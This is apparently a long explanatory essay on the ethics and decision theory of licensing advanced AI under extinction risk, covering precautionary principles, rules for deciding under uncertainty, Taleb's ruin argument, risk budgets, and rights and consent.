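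Caution can be justified even when reliable probabilities are available. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle has a better basis in giving worse scenarios extra weight, as Buchak's theory does, even when their probabilities are precise. A regulator who accepts this can be strict about extinction without first deciding whether Knight or Friedman was right.

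### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

The condition that no reliable probability can be given is easy to meet for extinction, because there is no record of similar events and expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude. It is harder to meet for some events that kill a million people. Analysts know something about past pandemics and how often groups have attempted biological attacks, so they can at least narrow the range of probabilities. As they learn more about how AI systems fail, the condition may also no longer be met for extinction.

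Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but maximin also requires an alternative whose worst outcome is acceptable, and refusing a licence may not provide one. A system that can help design pathogens might also help stop a pandemic, and a refusal might let a less careful developer take the lead. If both options could plausibly end in extinction, Gardiner's principle doesn't favour either. A developer who makes this argument should have to show that its system would reduce the other danger, since otherwise anyone could avoid the principle by inventing a disaster that only their product can prevent.

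The threat also has to be realistic. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% or more, and researchers have proposed ways it could happen. That is enough to take the possibility seriously for advanced systems in general. For a particular system, the regulator should ask whether it has the abilities those scenarios require. A model that only recognises tumours in X-rays lacks them, so it would not count as a realistic threat, however uncertain its exact risk is.

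The hardest condition to meet is that we lose little by being cautious. In the worked case, the licence's $10,000 a year per person would transform the lives of people in poor countries. Medical advances could matter even more, because some people would die waiting for them. Diminishing returns, as in Jones's models, make extra income less important to people who are already rich, but they don't reduce the value of longer lives.

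The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Jonathan Aldred defends the condition by interpreting it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Refusing any system with a realistic chance of causing extinction would then be justified, even if the system could cure every disease. This interpretation makes the condition easy to meet, but it also makes the benefits irrelevant, and most people don't think even the risk of their own death outweighs every possible benefit.

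A more modest solution is to consider what we would lose by refusing a particular system. If a safer system could provide most of the same benefits in three years, refusal would mean losing three years of benefits but keeping most of the later ones. Some people would die because of the delay, so the loss isn't small, but it is far smaller than the loss from a permanent ban. Gardiner's principle therefore supports delaying a dangerous system much better than it supports giving up advanced AI. Its support for delay is strongest when the system offers little that existing ones don't.

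### The worked case

Suppose analysts can say only that the licence worth $80 trillion a year carries a yearly extinction risk between 0.01% and 10%. Counting only people alive now, the licence breaks even at a risk of 0.1%. At 0.01%, its benefits exceed the expected loss by the equivalent of 7.2 million lives a year, but at 10% the expected loss exceeds the benefits by the equivalent of 792 million lives a year.

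The table shows what each rule recommends for this range and for two narrower ones. Maximax, the opposite of maximin, ranks options only by their best outcome. Minimax regret picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller.

| Rule | 0.01% to 10% | 0.01% to 0.15% | 0.01% to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Refuse | Refuse | License |
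| Hurwicz, best and worst outcomes | License if α is above 99.9% | Same | Same |
| Hurwicz, lowest and highest probabilities | License if α is above 99.1% | License if α is above 36% | License |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | License | License |
| Average of the two ends | Refuse | License | License |
| Sunstein's break-even test | No answer | No answer | License |
| Maximax | License | License | License |

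For the original range, even a regulator using cost-benefit analysis would probably refuse the licence, because only extreme optimism would support granting it. If the true risk is either 0.01% or 10%, the regulator would need to be more than 99% sure of the lower figure for the average to fall below 0.1%. Spreading the probability evenly over the range gives an average of about 5%, and spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.4%. Phillips-Robins and Gardiner could therefore agree about this system while disagreeing about whether uncertainty exists.

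Their dispute matters more in the middle column, where the top of the range is only slightly above the break-even point. There, a regulator using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would refuse the licence, while one using a simple average would grant it. In the last column, a regulator using maximin would refuse a system whose benefits are worth at least twice its expected harm on every credible estimate. That is a good reason not to use maximin when the regulator has any useful range of estimates.

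Counting future generations can make it unnecessary to choose a rule. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, the break-even point falls to about 0.007%, below all three ranges, so under Sunstein's test the licence would be refused in every case.

For this licence, cost-benefit analysis sets no limit on an event that kills a million people, so uncertainty about its probability matters only under a separate limit, such as the 1 in 100 million derived from British practice. If analysts put the yearly probability between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 1 million, the system meets that limit at the bottom of the range, but its risk is 100 times the limit at the top.

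A simple way to apply both limits, based on Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, is to require the highest credible estimate to fall below them. This gives developers a reason to find evidence that narrows the range of estimates, whereas a rule based on the lowest estimate would reward them for leaving dangers unstudied. The requirement also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are credible. A single expert allowed to submit an unexplained estimate of 50% could block every system, and a developer allowed to exclude critics could get any system approved. The regulator should therefore require each estimate to include a description of how the harm could happen and the evidence for it, and should publish its reasons for excluding any estimate.

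## Applying a precautionary principle to irreversible harm

A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for action against a danger that nobody has proved. A regulator follows one when it requires the highest credible estimate of a risk to fall below a limit. Gardiner's version applies only under narrow conditions, but treaties and declarations contain much broader ones. These principles matter most for irreversible harm, because harm that happens while a regulator waits for proof cannot be undone.

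Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) is the text to read first. This short article in the magazine *Regulation* (winter 2002–2003, from page 32) presents an objection that Sunstein also makes in *Laws of Fear*. Pages 1–10 of Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) contain a reply.

### The Rio and Wingspread versions

Governments adopted a cautiously worded version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference.

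| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Someone should take precautions |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective | None |
| Who must prove their case | Not stated | Whoever proposes the activity |

The Rio version requires very little. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points out that people who take no precautions still comply with it, provided they don't use scientific uncertainty as their excuse. An AI developer could therefore release a risky system and still comply by giving a different reason, such as that its rivals are about to release theirs.

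The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle applies too broadly, since almost any AI system threatens some harm to somebody's health. It also leaves open who has to take the precautions and who pays for them.

### Manson's three choices

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), which Turner and Hartzell summarise, Neil Manson showed that all versions of the principle have the same structure. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how strong the evidence must be, and a remedy specifies what to do. Three options for each would give 27 different versions.

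Suppose an AI model is good at biology. Experts have described how it could help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, and tests show that it has some of the necessary abilities. Nobody has described how it could cause extinction, but nobody can rule that out either.

| Damage | Knowledge | Remedy | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | It is possible, for all anyone knows | Ban | Banned |
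| Extinction | A described mechanism and some test evidence | Ban | Released |
| A million deaths | A described mechanism and some test evidence | Screen all users | Released to screened users |
| A million deaths | Proof that the model would cause them | Ban | Released |

The regulator's two limits fit the same scheme. The damage is a million deaths or extinction, the knowledge condition is that the highest credible estimate exceeds the limit, and the remedy is to refuse the licence.

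Manson calls rules like the one in the first row the catastrophe principle, and compares them to Pascal's argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers suffer forever. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. In the same way, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe itself. Requiring more evidence before the rule applies avoids this problem, but Turner and Hartzell warn that a rule that requires too much won't apply when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it.

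A precautionary principle also needs to specify its remedy carefully. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and repairing the damage afterwards. Survivors of a disaster that killed a million people could compensate families and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. A developer therefore can't offer insurance or a recovery plan as a substitute for preventing extinction.

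Even the word "irreversible" is unclear. Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, complains that Steel uses it for damage that merely takes a long time to heal, without saying how long it must take. Extinction is irreversible on any definition, but a regulator would have to define the word before applying it to an event that kills a million people.

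### Giving gloomy forecasts more weight

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), more than a decade before Rio. He argued that nobody can predict the distant effects of modern technology well, and that duties to the future will have no practical effect unless ethics includes a rule for dealing with this ignorance. His rule is to give the prophecy of doom "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss". The relevant section is "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", in chapter 2. Turner and Hartzell note that Jonas didn't say how much more heed to give the prophecy of doom.

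He also thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out less badly than they predicted, because people make such predictions to prevent them from coming true. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the passage. His view is fair to the alarmists, but it makes their forecasts hard to check, since a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

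The ethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that a rule like Jonas's distorts belief because it systematically discounts evidence on one side. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% probability that a system is dangerous and reads ten equally good studies. Five double the odds of danger and five halve them, so the probability should stay at 1%. If the analyst counts each worrying study twice, it rises to 24%. After 20 evenly divided studies counted this way, it reaches 91%, although it should still be 1%.

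According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders reply that scientists want the truth while regulators mainly want to avoid harm. Regulators can therefore be cautious in what they do without changing what they believe. Toxicologists, for example, usually set a limit for people by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, without having to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive.

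Jonas's rule is much easier to defend as a rule about action. In the worked case, experts should give their honest estimates, and the regulator can then add caution by applying its limits to the highest credible estimate.

Adding caution at several stages can make a rule far stricter than anyone intended. Manson raises this objection to Steel's precautionary principle, which covers how scientists weigh evidence, how governments choose a decision method and how regulators apply it. He thinks the same harm could count two or three times. If experts raise their risk estimates tenfold to be safe, and legislators make the limit ten times stricter for the same reason, the regulator will refuse systems that carry only a hundredth of the risk legislators find acceptable.

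### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, because people already guard against uncertain harms, as when they buy smoke alarms. He objects to strong versions, which require regulators to act on any risk with minimal scientific plausibility, even at high cost. Taken literally, these forbid every option, because regulation creates risks of its own and doing nothing leaves the original risk in place.

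Precautionary regulation can cause harm by removing benefits. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad medicines, but other patients may die while they wait for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards substitutes, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, which can cause deaths because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million.

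Sunstein's example is a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would result in more than 100 deaths a year. But the new limit might save as few as six people a year, and if each $7 million in costs leads to one death, it could also cause almost 30 deaths. A regulator who must avoid any plausible risk of death can therefore neither adopt the new limit nor keep the old one.

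He thinks people miss this because they see only some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. An AI regulator could similarly imagine a rogue system in detail and forget the patients the system might have cured.

Critics of the precautionary principle say that weak versions are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves, which Steel describes as a dilemma. He rejects several common responses. Requiring a minimum of evidence for a danger doesn't help if the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets that minimum. A regulator also can't declare side effects irrelevant, just as a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics against infection can't ignore the growth of resistant bacteria. Gardiner's version avoids contradiction, but Steel and Sunstein both see some merit in the objection that it is trivial.

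His own answer has three parts:

- Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat.
- The regulator adjusts the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy to each case.
- The remedy must be proportionate. This requires consistency, meaning that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it, and efficiency, meaning that the regulator prefers the cheapest consistent precaution.

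A regulator applying the principle first decides which harm to prevent, then picks the least demanding standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't forbid its own remedy. Steel's example is climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel doesn't consider that cost a catastrophe, so a rule against plausible catastrophes supports the tax and doesn't forbid it. Manson replies that Steel never explains what makes an economic loss catastrophic, or how to compare it with a loss of health.

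Steel's test works fairly well for the extinction limit, under which a regulator refuses any system that could plausibly cause extinction. Giving up benefits of $80 trillion a year would be an enormous loss but not extinction, so that loss doesn't make the rule forbid refusal. If refusing could also plausibly lead to extinction, the regulator has to raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two dangers meets it. If the evidence for both is equally good, the rule can't justify a refusal.

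The million-death limit is more likely to fail the test. The licence's benefits are worth as much as 8 million lives a year. If an eighth of that value came from lives saved by new medicines, refusing the licence would lead to a million deaths a year, so the same rule would forbid the refusal. The regulator would then have to compare the deaths a system may cause with the deaths it may prevent.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a precaution is worth what it costs. Efficiency only compares precautions with one another, so a regulator could satisfy both tests while giving up $80 trillion a year because of a plausible danger with a probability of 1 in 1 trillion. Steel's answer removes the contradiction that Sunstein found, but a regulator still needs a probability threshold or some other way to take benefits into account.

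### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The more reasonable reading is that a developer must show its system is safe to a stated standard. Critics sometimes take it to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody can provide.

The burden of proof can also be shared. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal in which opponents of an activity first provide some evidence that it could cause serious or irreversible harm, and proponents must then supply the information needed for approval. This suits AI well because developers of simple tools wouldn't have to disprove far-fetched routes to extinction.

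European law takes a middle course. The precautionary principle has been in the EU's treaties since 1992, according to AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). The European Commission's guidelines on using it (2000) require measures to be proportionate, to consider the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and to be open to review as evidence improves. Authorities may also make a company responsible for producing the evidence. According to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the guidelines call the choice of an acceptable risk "an entirely political responsibility". Scientists can therefore inform the regulator's two limits but shouldn't choose them.

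The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, places a similar burden on developers who sign it. They accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art safety measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

AEI, an American think tank, argues that risk frameworks built on the precautionary principle don't suit large language models, and prefers rules for specific applications. Such rules could work for a medical chatbot, but they would do little to stop someone from using a general model to design a pathogen, because that person wouldn't apply for approval.

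In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that the strength of evidence we require should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency doctors investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is worse. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. When the possible harm is extinction, Price thinks that very little evidence should be enough to take the danger seriously, and that anyone who wants to dismiss it has to meet a very high standard.

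He mainly argues against a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, whose editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price replies that leading AI scientists were among those giving the warnings, and that the editors had no comparable expertise to justify dismissing them. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future risks. He compares the case to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

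Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight for AI. If we read the figure as a yearly limit on the risk of extinction, it allows 800 expected deaths a year and is 80,000 times as high as the extended British limit.

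Price makes a strong case for investigating, but investigating a risk sacrifices much less than refusing a licence. Brian Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* warns that very one-sided burdens of proof lead to extreme conclusions, although he thinks expected value also supports great caution about new and transformative technologies. The regulator could investigate on the basis of one plausible mechanism and require stronger evidence before refusing a licence.

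### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Even a cautious regulator may miss a danger that builds up gradually. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh (2025) discusses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and gradual existential risks from AI. A sudden catastrophe resembles nuclear war, in which a few people with central control can trigger a disaster. A gradual one resembles a financial crisis. As AI spreads through politics, the economy and the military, these systems become connected and fragile, until a shock they would once have survived makes them collapse.

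Vredenburgh objects that a precautionary principle doesn't specify how many decisions to judge together. Suppose the rule applies to any yearly extinction risk above 1 in 10,000, and each newly licensed system adds 1 in 1 million. No single licence triggers the rule, but 200 licences together carry twice the threshold risk. A regulator who judges each licence separately would see large benefits and almost no danger, so the principle would favour approving them all, even though a regulator who considered them together should refuse some. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge such decisions one at a time, as they have with climate change.

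For sudden catastrophes, a limit on the combined risk of all systems largely solves this problem. Gradual catastrophes are harder, because the harm comes from how systems interact, and the regulator can't assign each licence a fixed share of it. They may also develop without any warning accidents. Banks with shrinking reserves could borrow from each other and seemed healthy until the whole system reached a tipping point. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks do with stress tests. An AI regulator could check, for example, whether hospitals and power grids would keep working if a widely used model failed for a week.

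### Taleb's argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, offer a reason to treat irreversible harm separately from all other harm. Sections III and X to XII contain the main argument. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who loses everything and has to leave the game. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance that ruin happens at some point in n exposures is

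1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99.995% after 100,000. A gambler who thinks one such bet is reasonable will presumably think the same of the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no benefit can outweigh it.

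"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)," by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, applies the principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. It doesn't rule out crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others. The paper accepts cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because a reactor accident is local, but it calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. By this test, the principle would also apply to an AI model that can copy itself or that anyone can download, because it could spread too.

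The claim of infinite cost is the weakest part, since humanity would not last forever anyway.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that the risk never falls. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and drops by a tenth every year as developers learn. The yearly risks then add up to 0.1% ÷ 0.1 = 1%, so the chance of ruin never exceeds 1%, however long people continue. If the risk falls more slowly, ruin can be certain eventually but take too long to matter. For example, if the risk is 0.1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the chance of ruin takes about 10^300 years to reach a half. Some risks also occur only once, and a regulator who has allowed ten gambles can still refuse the eleventh.

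Taleb and colleagues also assume that people can avoid the risk of ruin by declining to gamble. To the argument that genetically modified crops prevent famine, they reply that nobody should play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That is a good answer if the alternative is poverty, but not if the alternative may also end in ruin.

Suppose that without advanced AI, engineered pandemics carry an extinction risk of 0.05% a year. With AI, the total risk is 0.1% a year for 20 years, and then better defences lower it to 0.01%. Over a century, the chance of extinction is 4.9% without AI and 2.8% with it. The cumulative risk is higher with AI for the first 45 years and lower after that. If the regulator treats every risk of ruin as inevitable, it can't distinguish between these two paths.

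Taleb and colleagues recognise that protective measures can create new risks of ruin, and advise removing a source of danger rather than adding something to counter it. Their advice is a reason to distrust plans to build a powerful AI as a defence against other AI. But the advice rests on a general expectation that interventions in complex systems go wrong, and evidence about a particular defence could outweigh that expectation.

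Their argument is therefore a good reason to limit the total risk over many years as well as the risk in each year, but it doesn't justify a limit of zero.

### The worked case

Suppose each developer's systems have a combined 0.1% chance per year of causing extinction, which is the break-even point from the cost-benefit calculation that counted only people alive now. The table shows the total risk over a century if the risks are constant and independent.

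| Yearly risk per developer | One developer | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The 63% figure assumes that ten developers each run an independent 0.1% risk every year for 100 years, which gives 1 − 0.999^1,000. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety method and could only fail together, the total risk would stay at 9.5%, the same as for one developer. The actual risk is probably between these two figures, unless competition also makes each developer more reckless.

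A regulator can do the calculation in reverse. It starts with a limit for humanity and divides it by the number of years and developers. If humanity should face at most a 1% risk per century, each of ten developers may add

1% ÷ 100 years ÷ 10 developers = 1 in 100,000 a year

A developer that creates a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year is taking 100 times its share of the allowed risk, and in ten years it would use up the whole world's allowance for the century.

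The division lowers the limits suggested by existing safety rules. The American nuclear rule, which allows 0.1% of the existing risk, gave an extinction limit of 1 in 1 billion a year for each system. If that limit covers all AI systems together and the regulator licenses 20, each may carry only 1 in 20 billion. The million-death limit of 1 in 100 million likewise becomes 1 in 2 billion per system. An extinction limit of 1 in 1 million a year, the lenient end of the range that seemed reasonable for a single valuable system, would allow 20 systems a combined risk of about 1 in 500 over a century, 20 times Ord's estimate for all natural causes. That extinction limit would also be looser than the million-death limit, which makes no sense because an event that kills everyone also kills a million people.

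Nobody knows in advance how many systems there will be. A regulator that divides its risk limit among 20 systems and then receives 200 good applications has to reject most of them or reduce everyone's share, so it should keep part of the limit in reserve. It also has to subtract the risk from developers it doesn't control. If foreign developers already exceed the limit on total risk to humanity, nothing is left to divide. The regulator could still limit the risk its own developers add, but it couldn't keep the total within the limit.

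A limit that renews each century also lets risk accumulate, because surviving one century doesn't make the next one safer. If every century gets a new allowance of 1%, the total risk reaches 63% after 100 centuries. If the allowance starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never reaches 2%. A regulator could apply the same idea over shorter periods by publishing a schedule of falling limits when it grants the first licences, so that developers know how much safer their later systems will have to be.

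## Asking who bears the risk and whether they have agreed to it

A regulator that divides a risk limit among developers decides how much danger each may create. It still has to explain why any of them should be allowed to endanger 8 billion people, most of whom have not been asked whether they accept the risk.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003, *Erkenntnis* 59, pages 291–309) is the text to read first. He later expanded the argument in a book, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). Hansson tries to solve the problem that Robert Nozick set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (pages 73–78).

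### What a total leaves out

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas gives 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths must send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because it would be unfair to that one man. If the repairman volunteered, most people would feel differently, although the expected deaths would be the same.

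Totals also don't show who gets the benefits. A polluting factory may bring Sweden economic gains that outweigh the harm to health, while people living near the factory bear all of the harm and receive little of the gain. Similarly, the $80 trillion licence has an average benefit of $10,000 per person, but most people could get almost nothing.

### Whether imposing a risk violates a right

One way to protect individuals is to give them rights that a larger total benefit to others can't outweigh. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance no longer violates their rights.

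Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay *Imposing Risks* (1986) discusses cases of "pure" risk, in which nobody is harmed. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) gives the example of someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out, but he has surely been wronged. This suggests that people have a right not to be put at such risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

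A strict right of this kind would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies. It would even forbid making toast, because a toaster can start a fire that kills a neighbour.

Nozick doubts that anyone who believes in natural rights can solve this problem by setting a probability below which imposing a risk is allowed, even if the cut-off is lower for worse harms. On that view, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so no certain harm is too small to count, and it is hard to see what would justify a minimum for uncertain harms. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 1 billion chance of death has an expected cost of one cent, the same as the stolen penny.

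Smith describes two further problems with a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 500,000. Someone picks a revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and fires it at a stranger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below the cut-off, but the act still seems to violate the stranger's rights. A cut-off also favours spreading risk across more people. Dumping a chemical in a pond might give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while dumping it in a river gives a million people a 1 in 1 million chance each. A cut-off set between those figures would rule out only dumping in the pond, although dumping in the river has a 63% chance of harming somebody.

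The philosopher David McCarthy concludes that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that a wish for toast would then be enough to override a neighbour's right, which would make the right very weak. It doesn't answer this objection to say that the person making toast doesn't intend the risk, because someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger to get toast promised by a third party doesn't want to endanger anyone either.

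Smith proposes that we consider how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. If one of the revolvers fires, it is working normally, whereas a fatal toaster fire needs some fault or unusual accident to explain it. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. Like people who use toasters, developers want something useful, but they don't design a model's internal workings, so they may be unable to say whether a catastrophe would require a malfunction.

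Thomson also imagines a woman who accidentally causes her neighbour's death by turning on her stove. Thomson thinks the woman was allowed to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman argues in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) that these claims can't both be true, and rejects the second. If he is right, a regulator does nothing wrong by licensing an AI system on good evidence, even if the system later kills people.

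### Paying people for the risk

When nobody can get permission in advance, Nozick considers three policies: ban the risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if they compensate everyone exposed. Paying only those harmed is much simpler, but it works badly for deaths and not at all for extinction. If a million people died, a developer probably couldn't pay the $10 trillion at which the regulator values their lives.

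Paying everyone exposed to the risk avoids this problem, although the administrative costs could be enormous. Nozick therefore discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to a shared pool of ordinary risks, in which each person may impose such risks on others in return for letting others do the same. The pool is not perfectly fair, because a child who dies in traffic has borne the risks of other people's driving without ever getting to drive.

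### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks when they may override it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto, so you could stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. He reaches his own answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

| Others may expose a person to a risk if | Problem |
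|---|---|
| The total benefits are greater | One person can suffer for other people's gain |
| She gains more than she risks | She could stop strangers from driving, since their journeys don't help her |
| She gains from it, or from a system in which several people face the same risk | People can't trade different risks, such as those from two factories whose products they each use |
| It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society |
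| That system is also fair | Somebody has to define a fair share |

Under the last rule, Hansson's preliminary proposal, a developer must show that a risk is small compared with the total benefit and also give a reason why each particular person may be exposed to it. Hansson adds that such a reason overrides the person's right not to be exposed but doesn't cancel it. A developer with a licence could therefore still owe people something, such as further work to reduce the danger.

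The proposal explains why driving is acceptable and Russian roulette isn't, but "system" can be read too broadly. If a regulator may count every benefit of modern life, the system will look worthwhile even with almost any new danger added. A fairer comparison is between the existing system with advanced AI added and the same system without it.

### Judging prospects or losses

Contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every person. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Frick (2015) applies the theory to risk in *Contractualism and social risk*, using an example that Rüger (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

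| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name will die | 1,000 |

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives each child 8, while vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose vaccine 2 for her, and the same holds for every other child. Frick therefore judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. On this view vaccine 3 is the worst, because 1,000 children have no chance of survival.

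The rival ex post view is based on the losses of those who end up harmed. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill at least one child, whose complaint is stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view vaccine 1 is best. But some people will also die from driving or building work. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) acknowledges that the ex post view has to deal with the objection that it seems to forbid many useful activities.

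Rüger thinks the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot Zeta dead or injure the other 25, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. On both views, we should spare Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows which hostage would be shot. Each hostage's life then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures 25, so on the ex ante view we should let one person die. It seems wrong that the answer should depend on whether we can see into the boxes.

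An AI regulator faces a version of the same problem when deciding whether to license a system that could cause a disaster killing a million people. If nobody knows who would die, each person's risk is small and licensing the system may be in everyone's interest beforehand. If analysts then work out that the victims would mostly live in one poor region, those people have a much stronger complaint, even though the system hasn't changed.

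### When one event kills everyone

A fourth hypothetical vaccine is made in a single batch. It has a 99.9% chance of protecting every child and a 0.1% chance of failing, in which case they all die. Each child has the same prospects as with vaccine 2, and the expected deaths are again 1,000. But with vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die while the rest benefit, whereas with the fourth vaccine, most likely none will die.

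In terms of fairness, the single batch is no worse than vaccine 2 and may be better, since nobody benefits from another child's death. Fairness between individuals therefore can't explain why extinction would be worse than many separate deaths. Under contractualism, no individual has a stronger complaint when 8 billion people die than when one person does, and people who are never born can't complain. Such a theory gives no basis for the ratio of 8,000 between the regulator's two limits. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* concludes that contractualism favours helping the global poor over funding work on existential risk.

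A regulator that cares about the number of deaths or the survival of humanity should therefore add a fairness test to its other limits.

### Who gains from AI and who can refuse

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks of AI. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers and to governance actors such as governments and regulators. Developers are as exposed to extinction as everyone else, but they chose the work and are paid for it. Starr's finding that people accept larger risks when they take them voluntarily gives no reason to think the public would accept the same odds as developers.

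Driving is roughly reciprocal, because most people who face the danger from cars can also use them. Very few people can train an advanced AI model, so the public would have to benefit in some other way, such as through cheaper medicine or a share of the profits. A farmer with no internet connection faces the same extinction risk as an investor in an AI company and may gain very little.

Nobody can opt out of the risk that AI causes human extinction. People can sometimes move away from a chemical plant, but someone who never uses AI would still die in an extinction event. A user who agrees to a chatbot's terms of service has not consented to that risk, let alone consented on behalf of other people.

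If even one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would veto the licence, so unanimous consent is impossible. A regulator could instead ask what reasonable people would agree to, but Hansson points out that reasonable people may follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty. Some would use maximin and others expected value, so they would disagree about the same licence.

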